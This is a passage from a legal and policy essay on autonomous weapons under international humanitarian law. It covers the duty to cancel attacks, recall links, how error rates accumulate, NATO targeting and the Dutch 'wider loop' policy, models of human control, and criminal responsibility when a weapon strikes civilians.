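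On the other reading, the duty binds only people who are able to act. Jensen points out that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field gun, are impossible to cancel once they have begun. For these weapons, the duty has no practical effect after launch. States have never treated missiles as unlawful for this reason, which is strong evidence against a general duty to be able to cancel an attack until impact.

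Jensen is stricter about autonomous weapons, writing that all of them must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence that they receive from outside or develop themselves. He does not explain why they must meet a requirement that a missile does not. A likely reason is that a missile's target is settled when it leaves the aircraft, while a munition that is still searching has yet to select one. More can still go wrong, and there is usually more time to prevent it. His wording also leaves open whether a weapon must be able to respond to both kinds of evidence or could rely on its own sensors, without a communications link.

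The Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radar emissions and dives onto their source, shows how little an abort function may cover. Sari notes that it breaks off its attack automatically if the radar stops emitting before impact. This reduces the risk of hitting the wrong object. But a silent radar is usually still a military objective, so the law would often allow the attack to continue. On the basis of emissions alone, the Harpy would also carry on attacking an active radar with a bus full of civilians next to it.

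A more cautious design would disengage at any sign of civilians. Sari discusses this as a way to avoid having a machine judge proportionality. It demands less of the software, but it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and civilian buildings would be harder to avoid than civilians themselves. Such a weapon could do much to meet the duty to cancel, but it still could not act on facts that its sensors do not detect. If the air-defence unit surrendered by radio while the munition was overhead, headquarters would know that an attack on the unit's crews was now unlawful, but the munition would detect the same vehicles as before.

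The narrower reading fits the text and the history of projectiles better. An abort function can help an attacker comply with Article 57(2)(b), which does not explicitly require a human to watch every attack. But it does not replace a person who has other information and a means of using it. The draft text that states were negotiating in June 2026 is compatible with the narrower reading. According to Sari, it calls for human judgement and control but adds that this does not imply constant direct control.

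A commander might try to shorten the duty to cancel an attack by arguing that the attack begins after launch, but would gain very little. Sari notes that lawyers disagree on whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, or only when the weapon identifies or selects a target. The ICRC chooses activation, so in its view the duty to cancel lasts for the whole flight. If the attack began only at selection, there might be just a few seconds in which to cancel it. But the duties of planning and verification would still apply during the hours of searching beforehand, and the duty of constant care covers the entire operation either way.

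### Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall

A duty to cancel an attack only when feasible gives armies an incentive to buy weapons without recall links, because they could then truthfully say that cancelling was not feasible.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. It gives the example of a system that selects and attacks targets too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would allow a human to intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions "may require" the attacker to use that weapon instead. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons when only one can be deactivated quickly.

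This follows from the rule on choosing weapons, and it is sensible for a commander who has a choice. If she has two munitions that differ only in that one can be recalled, she should normally choose that one. The word "may" is needed because, in open sea far from any shipping, the ability to recall a weapon might protect nobody, and the rule would then give her no reason to prefer it.

Links also have a military disadvantage, because jamming can disable a weapon that depends on its operator. A recall link need not create this dependence, since a munition can be set to keep searching when it loses contact, though it can also be set to stop. The 2012 American directive, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to complete their engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to end them or ask an operator before continuing.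 A timer can end an engagement without any link, but it cannot respond to new information.

Schmitt and Thurnher compare an autonomous weapon with "other readily available systems", which is harder to do when a state has bought no alternatives. A commander cannot choose a weapon her army does not own, so earlier purchases limit what is feasible for her. Jensen's requirement would apply earlier, because he wants lawyers and engineers to test the ability to cancel an attack when they review a new weapon. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, argues more broadly that states must develop the capacity to gather information about targets, in proportion to their resources. If that is right, a rich state has a weaker excuse than a poor one for sending out weapons it can neither follow nor recall. But Article 57 mostly regulates attacks, and deriving a general duty to buy recall links from it would take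 a good deal of interpretation.

### The time since the last human decision

Even if no one has to be able to recall a weapon after launch, launching one that can't be recalled is harder to justify. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend advance judgement, write that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results that the commander did not anticipate, and "the less reasonable the decision to employ the autonomous weapon system generally becomes".

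Their example is a weapon programmed partly from a "pattern of life" analysis, a study of who normally comes and goes in an area and when. These patterns change. A street that was empty every evening last month may have a market this month, but the weapon's settings will still reflect the empty street.

For most weapons the time runs from launch, but if operators can adjust the settings by radio, it runs from the last moment they can do so. Schmitt and Thurnher add that commanders who send weapons underwater, or into areas with heavy jamming, should realise that the launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement.

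They contrast this with human-operated weapons, where people can sometimes keep judging whether a strike is lawful until impact. A footnote mentions the AGM-129A, an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At about 500 miles an hour, a flight of that length would take four hours, so weapons that aren't autonomous can also have a long delay between launch and impact. But someone who launches a cruise missile at a fixed site can study that site and consider how it might change in four hours, while the user of a searching munition has to consider how everywhere it might go could change.

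This is a considerable concession, because it makes the legality of advance control depend on how long the control has to last, though it sets no limit in hours. The ICRC similarly says changes that could invalidate the original assessment become more likely, and potentially larger, as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the situation becomes less stable.

### How errors accumulate

The risk grows with time for two reasons. The commander's information goes out of date, which is Schmitt and Thurnher's concern. Even if nothing changes, the weapon encounters more civilian objects and has more chances to make a mistake.

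An example with invented numbers illustrates the second effect. A weapon watches a road for radar vehicles, and 200 civilian trucks pass in six hours. The weapon has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking each truck for a radar vehicle and striking it, and it has enough charges not to run out. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 200 × 0.005, or one. The chance that all 200 trucks pass safely is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 63 per cent.

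Over 24 hours at the same rate, 800 trucks pass. With the weapon's accuracy unchanged, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises to four, and the chance of at least one rises to about 98 per cent.

| Mission | Trucks passing | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, no link | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 6 hours, no link | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 24 hours, no link | 800 | 4 | 98% |
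| 6 hours, operator stops four in five mistaken strikes | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 24 hours, operator stops four in five mistaken strikes | 800 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 24 hours, operator recalls the weapon after its first wrongful strike | up to 800 | 0.98 | 98% |

A shorter mission makes a wrongful strike much less likely. Without a link, the commander would have to end the mission after ten trucks, or about 18 minutes, to keep the chance of one below 5 per cent.

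The benefit of a link depends on when the operator learns of a mistake. If she sees an image before each strike and stops four out of five errors, the expected number of wrongful strikes over six hours falls from one to 0.2. If she learns of an error only from the explosion, she can prevent the second wrongful strike but not the first. Over 24 hours, recalling the weapon after the first wrongful strike reduces the expected number from four to just under one, but the chance of at least one stays at 98 per cent.

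Jamming weakens the protection. Suppose the same operator has a working link only half the time, at random, and the weapon attacks anyway when the link is down. The chance of a wrongful strike in six hours is about 45 per cent, instead of 18. If the weapon holds fire when the link is down, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but it misses about half the radar vehicles it would otherwise have attacked.

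The percentages assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one truck does not change the chance of a mistake about the next. Real errors often come in groups. The software might misidentify every tanker in a convoy of similar water tankers, or low sun might affect the sensor for an hour. In an extreme case, there might be a 0.5 per cent chance of a fault that makes the weapon strike every truck, and without the fault it would strike none. The expected number of wrongful strikes over six hours would still be one, because it does not depend on independence, but the chance of any wrongful strike would be only 0.5 per cent, and all 200 trucks would then be struck. A recall link would be especially valuable when errors come in groups, since an operator who saw the first strikes could prevent most of the rest.

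The calculation also assumes that the traffic stays the same. If the commander relied on last week's count and an evacuation has since tripled the traffic, 600 trucks pass in six hours. She should then expect three wrongful strikes from the same weapon, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

None of these figures determines whether a launch is lawful. A commander who knows the error rate and the traffic must account for the likely mistakes before she launches, and cannot later claim that they became apparent only after launch. The duty to cancel matters more for facts she did not know at launch, such as the evacuation.

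The military gain also changes with time. If radar vehicles pass at a steady rate, a longer mission destroys more of them and more trucks, in roughly the same proportion. But if there were only four radar vehicles and the weapon has hit them all by the third hour, any later strike is a mistake. A commander who knows this and has a link to the weapon must stop it. Without a link, she would have had to set it before launch to stop after four strikes, and if one of those hit a truck, the weapon would stop with one radar vehicle still undestroyed.

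## Control through planning, programming and limits on use

A limit of four strikes is one of many decisions that people make before anyone launches a weapon. Some researchers and the Dutch government have argued that people control force mainly through these earlier decisions, and that they can still do so when the weapon is autonomous. Much of the evidence comes from Merel Ekelhof, who studied how NATO forces choose and attack targets.

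### From the objective to the damage report

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, and on courses and exercises Ekelhof attended. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice. Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, decides that military action is necessary. It sets the political aims, any restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets. In the first phase, the commander of the joint force turns these into military objectives and tasks, with limits on civilian harm. In the second, staff analyse possible targets, check that they are valid and rank them on a list. In the third, they match each target to a weapon or to a non-lethal method such as electronic jamming. The remaining phases cover assigning the mission to a unit, carrying it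 out and assessing the result.

Staff may therefore select a target before anyone has chosen a weapon for it, or decided to use one at all. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post, goes step by step through the mission of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night without seeing it. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, a recommended number and type of bombs, and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The estimated civilian harm is low if the pilot keeps to the planned precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target.

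In the air, the pilot follows a cycle called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to within range of its coordinates. Fixing a target normally means identifying it with sensors, but the weather prevents this, so the pilot relies on the checks made at headquarters. A building needs little tracking. The "target" step covers the law, civilian harm and the risk to friendly troops, but others have already dealt with these, and the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again. When the computer gives the cue, the pilot presses a switch to release the bomb. Afterwards, the pilot may only be able to report that the bomb hit, so others must find out what it destroyed.

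By the time the pilot releases a weapon, others have decided what to attack, with which weapon, at which point and with what expected harm to civilians. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control". She would ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical targeting decisions, and thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful human control.

The process can also go wrong even when everyone follows it. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staff absorbed in daily details can lose sight of their objectives and slip into "blind target servicing".

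An autonomous munition need not reduce the number of human decisions, but it changes what some of them are about.

| Stage | Bombing a known compound | Hunting radar vehicles with an autonomous munition |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The commander decides what the campaign needs | The same |
| Target | Staff approve one compound | Staff approve a type of vehicle |
| Civilian harm | Staff estimate it for that compound | Staff estimate it for anywhere in the search area |
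| Weapon | Staff choose the bombs and the points to hit | Staff choose the munition, its settings, area and time limit |
| Last human act | The pilot releases a bomb at known coordinates | The commander orders the launch |
| Strike | The bomb flies to the coordinates | The munition finds a vehicle that fits and attacks it |
| Assessment | Staff check what the bomb destroyed | Staff first have to find out what the munition attacked |

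### The Dutch "wider loop"

Dutch policy took a similar view of targeting. In October 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law published *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wanted meaningful human control over every use of autonomous weapons, and said that people have a crucial role in the decisions leading up to deployment. The government used their working definition in a letter to parliament of 4 March 2016. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets that match programmed characteristics, after humans have decided to use it, and no human can stop the attack once it has begun. The government was therefore defending advance control in the hardest case, where nobody can recall the weapon.

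The Dutch government said that humans remain in the "wider loop" of an autonomous weapon. In its account, people select the targets and the weapon, plan the mission and assess possible collateral damage before use. The weapon then acts within the conditions they have set, and people assess the effects afterwards. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, similarly relied on NATO's procedures to argue that states could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations.

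The green party GroenLinks objected that the government should insist on a human at least "on the loop", and called for a ban. The Dutch government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if armies use them responsibly. It rejected fully autonomous weapons, which it said are not under human control. Under this distinction, the same munition could belong to either group, depending on how carefully an army planned its use.

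In 2021 the Dutch government still held that humans must always be in the wider loop, but promised to review its position after receiving new advice. That December, the two advisory bodies (2021) reported that any use of fully autonomous weapons would be unlawful and that states must prohibit them. The government had already rejected weapons it called fully autonomous, so the effect of this advice depends on whether a weapon controlled only through the wider loop counts as fully autonomous.

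Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), call the Dutch "wider loop" approach overly permissive. They distinguish deliberate targeting, against targets that planners already know and can map, from dynamic targeting, against targets that appear during the operation. The approach works for a known target, such as a compound, because staff can examine it beforehand. They consider it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, and deeply problematic when the weapon operates among civilians without further human restraint.

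NATO forces also attack targets that appear after take-off. A pilot on such a dynamic mission may at first know only which area to patrol and when, and later receive very little information about the target or the reasons for attacking it. But people still go through the steps from finding to engaging for that particular target, only faster. An unsupervised munition performs several of those steps itself, so this criticism still holds.

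### Software as a means of control

The legal scholar Tim McFarland makes a more general case for advance control on the ICRC's blog, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". He argues that because people write the software, they define the process by which the weapon selects targets, even if a person would select them differently. On this view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon replaces a decision that someone would make during the attack with a process that someone specified earlier, rather than handing the decision to a machine. The commander may make "broader, more policy-like decisions", such as to attack all radar vehicles of one type in one area, and rely on the software to apply them to each vehicle.

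McFarland thinks meaningful control requires whatever human or technical measures will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intentions and the law. Some operations may need a lot of direct human involvement, and others none after launch. He does not claim that control in advance is always good enough.

A reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that continues to learn. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what it could learn and verify that its behaviour stayed within those limits. A related problem affects weapons that stop learning before launch. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but nobody writes the rule that a trained network uses to distinguish a radar vehicle from a truck. If the network has learned to respond to desert paint, it fails the tracking test, and it is hard to argue that a human specified the process.

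Others look beyond the operator. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a strike that kills six noncombatants, and raises questions about the control exercised by the weapon's designers and by the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued from an analysis of recent military operations that focusing narrowly on the "trigger pull" would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Roff wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that meaningful human control includes the processes and doctrines people create to manage war, and so extends beyond single engagements.

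These are good reasons to regulate design and planning as well as the launch. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, goes further and argues that "human beings are always in control" of these weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. The term "human control" would then not distinguish a careful launch from a reckless one, since people design and launch the weapon in both cases. But Deveraux also proposes detailed rules on training, authority and planning.

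### Authorising a weapon's actions in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", a formal document in which a commander would authorise a weapon's future actions for a period when nobody could intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. The proposal is meant for operations too fast for people to follow, such as defence against cyberattacks, and for ones so slow that their attention would drift, such as a long underwater patrol.

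The commander would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down a fast system to examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to see its important choices close together. The directive would then describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suited, and its permitted missions and actions. It would also record the commander's aims and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and who was responsible for which functions. The weapon would keep records for people to review afterwards.

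Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent, advance care directives, has a mixed record. Directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence shows that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and discussing every possible situation beforehand is very hard. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. Devitt argues that armies can nevertheless restrict autonomous systems to a small set of actions, and that a machine cannot change its mind about what it has been directed to do.

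Devitt does not fully deal with two other differences between a patient's directive and a commander's. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive and applies it to the patient's actual condition, whereas a munition without a communications link applies its own instructions. A patient also has the right to make decisions about her own body, but a commander's signature gives her no additional right to endanger other people. A directive cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The proposal is more useful for making commanders think carefully and for showing afterwards what they knew. Devitt recognises that a directive is only as good as the information behind it, and that a commander who received misleading or partial information has not properly authorised anything.

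### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its use without supervision

In their 2020 study for the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues accept that several people share control, but insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. They define the point of use as the period from the weapon's activation to the end of the attack. They say the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific place where it is used, and must exercise judgement over the use of force in each specific attack. Users can meet these requirements through three kinds of measures.

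The first limits are on what the weapon may attack. A warship or an incoming missile is a military objective by its nature and is unlikely to stop being one during a short attack, whereas a bridge is a military objective only in some circumstances, which may change while the weapon is searching. Staff can also put hospitals and schools on a no-strike list. Other limits cover how long the weapon operates, how far it can move, and the number and type of munitions it can release. The weapon should have a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.

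Armed forces can control the area around an autonomous weapon to keep civilians away. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce an exclusion zone. On land, they can put up barriers and warnings, as they do around anti-vehicle mines. These measures are much harder to apply in a town. Even with them in place, the user has to assess distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Supervision needs a working link, an understandable display and enough time to act. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. People are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, and generally do better when they have an active role. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if an operator rubber-stamps targets chosen by software, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

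The study came out of a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, where participants tried combinations of these measures in fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every scenario. When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stricter. If the enemy might jam the link, for instance, the user needs a narrower class of target and a reliable fail-safe. Most attacks would need all three kinds of control. Attacks on people would probably always need supervision or remote control, because at any moment a soldier can surrender or a civilian can stop taking part in the fighting. Some attacks on objects might not need supervision, if the other limits gave enough certainty that nobody protected by the law was at risk.

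The ICRC has since taken stricter positions. In 2021, Devitt reports, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people, and for effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. Its March 2026 position paper also makes supervision the default, though it allows exceptions, whereas the 2020 study called for intervention only where necessary.

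### Strict control by default

Amoroso and Tamburrini think a commander should not be free to work out the right combination for each attack. They propose a treaty that starts with strict control and relaxes it only for weapons and uses that states have agreed on. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
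3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, but a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set at planning or activation, without further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions as "if–then" rules based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for a known target, or for a mission in a simple environment if a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending occupied ships, vehicles and bases. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason for stricter control. Level 5, which includes the Dutch wider loop for an unsupervised weapon, is never acceptable.

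The two models give these results for three weapons:

| Use | Combining the three kinds of limits | Strict control by default |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence at sea | Acceptable with a narrow class of target, short activation and few civilians nearby | Level 4: the operator can stop it |
| A munition hunting vehicles in a city | A small area, a short mission and continuous supervision, or no launch | Level 1 or 2: a person chooses each target |
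| A munition hunting radar vehicles in empty desert | May be acceptable without supervision if the other limits are strict enough | Level 3 at least, and stricter if it loiters |

Both models allow the ship's missile defence, but for different reasons. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot keep up with many incoming missiles, so the limits on targets and surroundings must be tighter to compensate. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on the operator's power to stop the weapon, which is of little use when she has seven seconds to judge a missile. The first explanation is better, and it also shows why the same gun would need tighter limits near an airport.

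The city is a harder case because the commander cannot clear the streets of civilians, and her planning assumptions may soon be wrong. Under the combined limits, a munition could select a van as long as an operator was watching and could stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require her to choose the van herself, so the munition would no longer select its own targets. If jamming cut the link, the munition would have to hold fire under either model. Deciding everything before launch, as in the wider loop, would satisfy neither model.

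They disagree most over the desert case. If surveillance has shown that the area is empty and the munition searches it for ten minutes, having a person approve each radar vehicle may add very little. Requiring approval also makes the weapon depend on a communications link that the enemy will try to jam. But Boulanin and colleagues do not say how small or how empty an area must be, so an army under pressure could gradually relax the limits. A strict default makes that harder and covers weapons that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. But states would have to agree on every exception, including those for missile defences that navies already use.

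Deveraux recommends almost the reverse, that commanders be free to use autonomous weapons unless a rule forbids it. The Pentagon could prohibit attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Staff would have to specify flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon could operate without human contact. But Deveraux opposes limiting the weapons to a short list of targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, because that would make them less useful. Deveraux's approach might permit the desert mission without a link, and would leave much of the decision about a city to the commander.

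### Reviewing software that changes in the field

Commanders can set sensible limits only if they know how the weapon will behave. That knowledge can go out of date when engineers update the weapon's software. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025), the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Engineers might have to retrain the software within hours. McKee and Colclough ask when such a change needs a new legal review.

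Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States is not bound by it, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review all new or modified weapons. They check that the weapon is not unlawful in itself, and may recommend restrictions on its use. If soldiers substantially change the intended use or anticipated effects of a weapon already in service, a central Army legal office must carry out a new review. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine.

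They suggest three remedies. Lawyers attached to units could do a preliminary review and send it up for final approval. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications. Or the central office could set up a faster board that uses AI to help decide which cases are urgent. They also want the Army to define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification, including when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

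Retraining the weapon on tanks with tyres might also make it mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for a tank. Yet the update seems minor by the Army's test, because the weapon's purpose and warhead stay the same. A good definition would therefore cover any update that could significantly change which civilian objects the weapon attacks. If an update causes more mistakes in towns, the weapon may still be lawful, but commanders might have to use it in a smaller area or under supervision.

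Faster legal review would do little to shorten the time needed for testing. Suppose that engineers test the update on 300 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a tank. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, they would still get this result about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which may be too high for a busy town. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. The test vehicles would also have to resemble those in the area of the attack, and 3,000 pictures of the same few trucks would be much weaker evidence.

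The second remedy is probably the most promising, if the first review also sets the tests that later updates must pass. Engineers could collect thousands of pictures of civilian vehicles before a war and test every update on them in minutes. A theatre lawyer could then concentrate on anything new, such as trailers carrying tyres. McFarland left open whether lawyers should review each new behaviour of a learning weapon or the learning process itself. This remedy suggests that they could approve the process and its limits in advance, and review again when an update failed a test or went beyond those limits.

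Commanders and operators would also need to know what had changed in the software. Deveraux proposes special certification for people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons or operate them, but training on an earlier version could give them false confidence in the new one. Deveraux also suggests a database of unintended engagements, similar to the one the US military uses for aviation accidents, with reports going to the people responsible for developing the weapons and training their users. If a weapon attacked a trailer by mistake, other units should hear about it before they launched the same version.

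## Who is responsible when no human controlled the engagement

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farm trailer for a tank and kills the driver, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. In its 2012 call for a ban, quoted by Schmitt, Human Rights Watch wrote that there is "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for the unlawful acts of fully autonomous weapons. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), it asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court, and it warned on the report's release that all the humans might escape liability. Lawyers now call this problem the accountability gap or responsibility gap.

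### Schmitt's answer, person by person

Schmitt argues that someone can be responsible without controlling the engagement. One example is a programmer who sets a weapon to commit war crimes, though Schmitt hopes that such programming is improbable. He thinks it more likely that an operator will use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in a place where the two are mixed, which he regards as the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander is also criminally responsible if they order the attack, know that it is about to happen and do not stop it, or learn of it later and do nothing to hold the people involved accountable.

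This covers the worst cases, but the programmer and the operator may be harder to convict than Schmitt suggests. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, without a specific war in mind. Gaeta is discussing software that fails, but a programmer who built in a crime on purpose might try the same defence. An engineer who writes target descriptions for a war already under way could not use that defence. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons might also bind the individuals who develop them, so that a serious breach could be a crime, but says nobody has properly explored this idea.

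The operator is difficult to hold responsible because of how the crime is defined. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares Additional Protocol I with the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Both treaties criminalise attacks directed at civilians and disproportionate attacks, but neither makes it a separate crime to attack without distinguishing between civilians and military targets. Judges at the ICC and at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have dealt with this by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed at civilians. Bo notes that the two differ, because an attacker who does not aim properly at anything is not aiming at civilians.

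### A careful launch and a civilian bus

Schmitt's list leaves out the case in which everyone has behaved well. In Bo's example, a weapon programmed to attack a tank instead strikes a bus full of civilians. Suppose engineers had tested this weapon on thousands of civilian vehicles, and it mistook one in a thousand for a tank. The commander had watched the road for two days, seen almost no civilian traffic, and limited the weapon to one hour of operation. Then a bridge closed elsewhere, and the weapon destroyed a bus that had detoured onto the road.

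Nobody here programmed the weapon to commit a crime, used a weapon that couldn't distinguish civilians from combatants, or covered anything up. Schmitt compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a missile that loses its guidance but does not discuss who would be responsible for the deaths. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, also expects larger accidents, in which a weapon sinks a cruise ship or shoots down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. These events would look like war crimes, but Crootof argues nobody would be criminally liable for them under existing international law.

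### Whether the launch caused the deaths

A crime normally requires an act as well as a guilty mind. Some theorists think software could itself perform the act, and one of them counts any movement of a robot's arm as an act. Gaeta rejects this and treats the weapon as a tool of the person who uses it. For these war crimes, the act is directing or launching an attack, which the commander did. The ICC's definitions list that act separately from the target's civilian status, so the commander has still performed it if a software fault sends the weapon to the wrong vehicle. Bo cites Gaeta as saying this is unclear, but Gaeta raises the question and then answers it.

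Whether a prosecutor must prove causation depends on the treaty. Under the Rome Statute, the crime of attacking civilians consists of the attack itself, so a prosecutor at the ICC does not have to prove that it killed anyone. The parallel crime in Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so a prosecutor must show that the attack caused it.

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the deaths would have happened without the defendant's act, and here they would not have. Common-law lawyers then ask whether the act was a "proximate cause", which depends more on whether the harm was foreseeable than on how soon it followed. Someone who posts a poisoned cake can be guilty of murder when the recipient eats it a week later. Another person's free and deliberate act may break the chain of causation, but a weapon's classification of a bus is not such an act.

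A person can therefore cause a death without performing the last human act, and in the bus case the launch was the last human act anyway. A programmer is in a different position because the commander's decision came after his work. If she ignored a warning not to use the weapon near buses, her decision might well break the chain of causation between his work and the deaths.

Bo expects courts to ask what the developer and the user could foresee, but warns that courts may be unable to answer this when nobody can explain how the software works. The bus case seems easier because the engineers knew that the weapon sometimes misidentified civilian vehicles as tanks, even if they never find out why it did so this time. Criminal law seldom requires a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would occur.

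### What the commander must have known

Proving that the commander had a guilty mind is much harder. She might want to kill civilians, or be practically certain that she will. She might foresee a risk and accept it, which lawyers in many European countries call *dolus eventualis*. Recklessness, the nearest common-law idea, means consciously taking an unjustified risk. If she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, she is only negligent.

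Protocol I applies to people who attack civilians "wilfully", which Bo says can include recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets the ICC's Katanga judgment as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. Bo agrees about recklessness but reports that experts still disagree about *dolus eventualis*.

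| The commander's state of mind at launch | Guilty under Protocol I? | Guilty under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| She is practically certain that the weapon will hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| She sees a serious risk to civilians and launches anyway | Probably | Disputed at best |
| She carelessly overlooks the risk | Probably not | No |
| She knows of a small error rate and has taken precautions | No | No |

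The commander in the bus case belongs in the last row. Almost every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, and knowing about a small risk that she has tried to reduce does not make her reckless.

The case is different when the error rate is high. When the radar-hunting munition flew over a town at its normal setting, the commander could expect two strikes on civilian trucks, and the chance of at least one was about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Launching it anyway would be reckless, but her lawyer could argue at the ICC that 87 per cent is not practical certainty. The prosecutor might have a stronger case for the crime of disproportionate attack, but the Rome Statute covers that crime only in wars between states.

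Small error rates also add up over a campaign. If an army launches 5,000 attacks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting civilians by mistake, the general in charge can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will, but no commander under him knows that her own attack will. It would be strange to convict the general on this basis alone, because he does not know that any particular attack will hit civilians, and anyone who orders a long artillery campaign can be just as sure of an accident.

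Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) argues that a lower standard, such as recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But even these standards would fail to cover most cases, because working with the machine changes what people perceive and understand. The article is about semi-autonomous weapons and software that helps people choose targets, but the problem applies at least as much when nobody looks at the target, because a commander can't consciously accept a risk she doesn't see.

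After a weapon's first accident, a commander can better foresee the next one. Gaeta suggests that someone who uses a weapon with a history of attacking the wrong targets may have intent. One earlier mistake would hardly make another practically certain, so this argument would probably succeed at the ICC only if the mistakes were frequent or the same conditions were sure to recur. An earlier mistake would be better evidence of recklessness. If investigators find that the weapon mistakes buses with roof racks for tanks, a commander who has read their report and launches it along a bus route can't plausibly call the next such strike an accident. Armies therefore need to make sure that commanders read these reports, because a commander who hasn't is harder to convict.

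### An operator who watches and does nothing

Suppose an operator sees the bus on her screen and lets the attack continue. Bo identifies a further gap here, because the treaties describe unlawful attacks as things people do, such as "launching" one. Neither treaty makes it a crime in itself to neglect precautions, including the duty to suspend an attack.

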